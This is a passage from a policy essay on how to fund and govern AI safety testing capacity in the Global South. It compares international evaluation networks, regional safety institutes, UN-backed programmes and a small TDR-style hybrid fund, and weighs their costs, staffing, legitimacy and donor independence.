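A small group of governments can work fast. The network began in November 2024, and by July 2025 it had run the joint tests on languages and on AI agents. Kenya took part in both. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* records that a US government centre founded the network, but the United States is not among the participants listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) or its companion page, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

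Countries without an institute get little from the network except advice. In July, NAAIMES (2026) published a guide for evaluators inside and outside government, which covers how to choose tests, compare models fairly and keep proper logs. France's institute has added that evaluators who are short of money should first settle which decision a test is meant to inform, then run a light test, and go deeper only if it finds something. A team in Kumasi could follow all of this advice but would still need funding.

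The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, is made up of research and civil society organisations rather than governments. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch reports five projects for the first year:

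- tests of AI models in several languages
- a classification of harms to women, for use in incident records
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why the health work matters. In some local languages, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken would describe this in words that literally mean "thrown away water". A chatbot that relied on the literal translation could miss an emergency.

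The network's first big publication will be a Global South AI Safety Report, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) announced it in May, with the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland as the target. The report is supposed to cover how people in the Global South use AI, what harms follow, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. That would help a future fund choose its priorities.

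The network's budget does not seem to be public. At the launch, Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data, and the Global Center on AI Governance lists Meta, Google and the Gates Foundation among its own research partners. These ties do not show that companies influence the network's work. But the network has asked the UN for independent evaluation in place of industry self-reporting, and that request would be more persuasive if the network published a list of its funders and what each one pays for.

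Both networks also draw on a small pool of people. The Global Center on AI Governance helped found one of them and co-leads AI4D's new hub. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out at the launch that several safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to work on problems that need more than one country. A new fund could easily make this worse by setting up another network instead of paying the existing ones to do research.

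### Regional safety institutes

Urvashi Aneja told the same audience that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners from Encode, an AI policy group, had proposed institutes that could each serve a whole region. Their paper, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, asked rich countries to help set these up in the Global South. It called for a feasibility study within six months, a detailed plan with funding proposals within a year, and the first groundwork within two years (early 2027).

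Under the proposal, existing institutes would adapt their safety methods to local laws and languages, host fellows from poorer countries, and agree in advance how to send experts in an emergency. The campaigners saw the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership that helps countries prepare for epidemics, as a possible model. No feasibility study seems to have followed. The closest equivalent so far is probably AI4D's hub in Cape Town, which has a narrower scope.

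One objection to new institutes is their cost. The existing institutes have an average budget of about $10 million a year, so one for each of Africa's 54 countries would cost about $540 million a year. Five regional institutes would cost about $50 million, which is still twice TDR's planned budget. A regional institute could start smaller, perhaps with $2 million and no work on frontier models, but it would then have less to offer the governments sharing it.

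Staffing may be a harder problem than cost. If each of the five institutes needed 30 technical staff, they would have to find 150 people in a field where the best-known African fellowship had money for six. They would probably hire many from universities, leaving even fewer people there to supervise students. Podar and colleagues accept that many of these countries lack the infrastructure and institutional capacity to manage AI risks, and hope that exchanges and fellowships will help. That seems right, but the training would have to come before the institutes.

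Governments would also have to agree on a host. Nigeria and Ethiopia might not accept a Kenyan institute's judgement of a system their own ministries had bought. But a regional institute would be harder for any one ministry to silence than a national one.

### Speed against legitimacy

At Bridgetown, Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. No foundation could bring together as many governments. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Global Issues reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

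The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026, 18 months after governments agreed to create it. They settled its terms of reference in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) gives the vote on the members as 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. That is a large majority, but 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. To create a research fund, governments would have to agree on money as well as members, and they usually find money harder to agree on.

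IDRC planned to start the programme less than five months after its open call, but IDRC and FCDO had chosen the subject. A group in Dakar that wanted to test whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests in Wolof could not have applied for funding to do so under that call. A single funder can also end a programme with one budget decision, and its grantees have no formal way to object.

UN backing may help less with AI safety research than it did with TDR. WHO's name helped TDR because foreigners often ran the trials. A public university in Kampala that already trains the city's doctors doesn't need a UN agency to introduce it to hospitals there. If local researchers lead the work, as they should, a programme gets much of its access from them. UN backing would still help with projects that cross borders, and with governments that distrust the funder.

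### A small fund with a TDR-style board

A fund outside the UN could copy TDR's board and still make grants quickly. For example, three or four governments and a few foundations could set up a charity with $5 million a year. At the prices used earlier for a $25 million programme, this would pay for eight research groups, 15 year-long fellowships and 15 computing allowances, with 17% left for administration.

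The board might have 12 seats: four for funders, four for governments of lower-resource countries, and four for research and civil society organisations. Funders could not pass anything alone, and AI developers would have no seat. As at TDR, scientists would review proposals and the board would set priorities.

Membership could be based on shared problems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends coalitions of countries with the same needs instead of the usual division into North and South. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could form one because their clinics all need health chatbots that work in Swahili. They would not first have to agree on how the world should govern AI.

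The Datafication and Democracy Fund does something similar on a tiny scale, paying for short research and advocacy projects on how the use of data affects democracy. Three organisations from the Global South sit on the committee that awards its grants. Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund awards new round of Global South projects* reports more than 80 proposals for the second round, which had only a little over $72,000 to award, according to African Eye Report's *Global South Alliance Launches Fund to Support Research on Datafication and Democracy*. The fund shows that organisations in the Global South can run a competitive fund together, but not how a single donor giving $5 million would affect their independence.

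Compared with a UN programme, the hybrid would lose several things:

- **Legal protection.** WHO has immunity from lawsuits in most countries, which would make it hard for a company to sue over a report that WHO published. A charity has no such immunity, and one long court case could use up a year's grants.
- **Weight.** A developer can ignore 12 board members more easily than a body that answers to nearly every government. The fund would also have a harder time persuading countries to accept one another's test results.
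- **Staying power.** TDR has outlasted several financial crises, partly because four agencies own it. A foundation's trustees may want to move on after three years.
- **Reach.** Countries that nobody invited at the start would have no right to a seat, and those are likely to be the poorest ones.

It would also need a limit on each donor's share, so that no government paid 83% of the budget, as the UK does at AI4D.

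The cheaper option is to ask AI4D to add grants for safety testing. IDRC already has staff, contracts and twelve university laboratories, so it could probably issue a call for proposals within months. But IDRC and FCDO would still hold the money, and an outside board could only advise them unless they agreed to be bound by its votes. It would be worth asking them before anyone registers a new charity.

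A hybrid could also adopt a more formal legal structure later, as EDCTP did twice. UN agencies could become co-sponsors once the fund had some results to show, which would give it some of the standing it lacked at the start. African countries, however, waited about a decade for a formal role in running EDCTP, so a new fund should write their votes into its founding rules.
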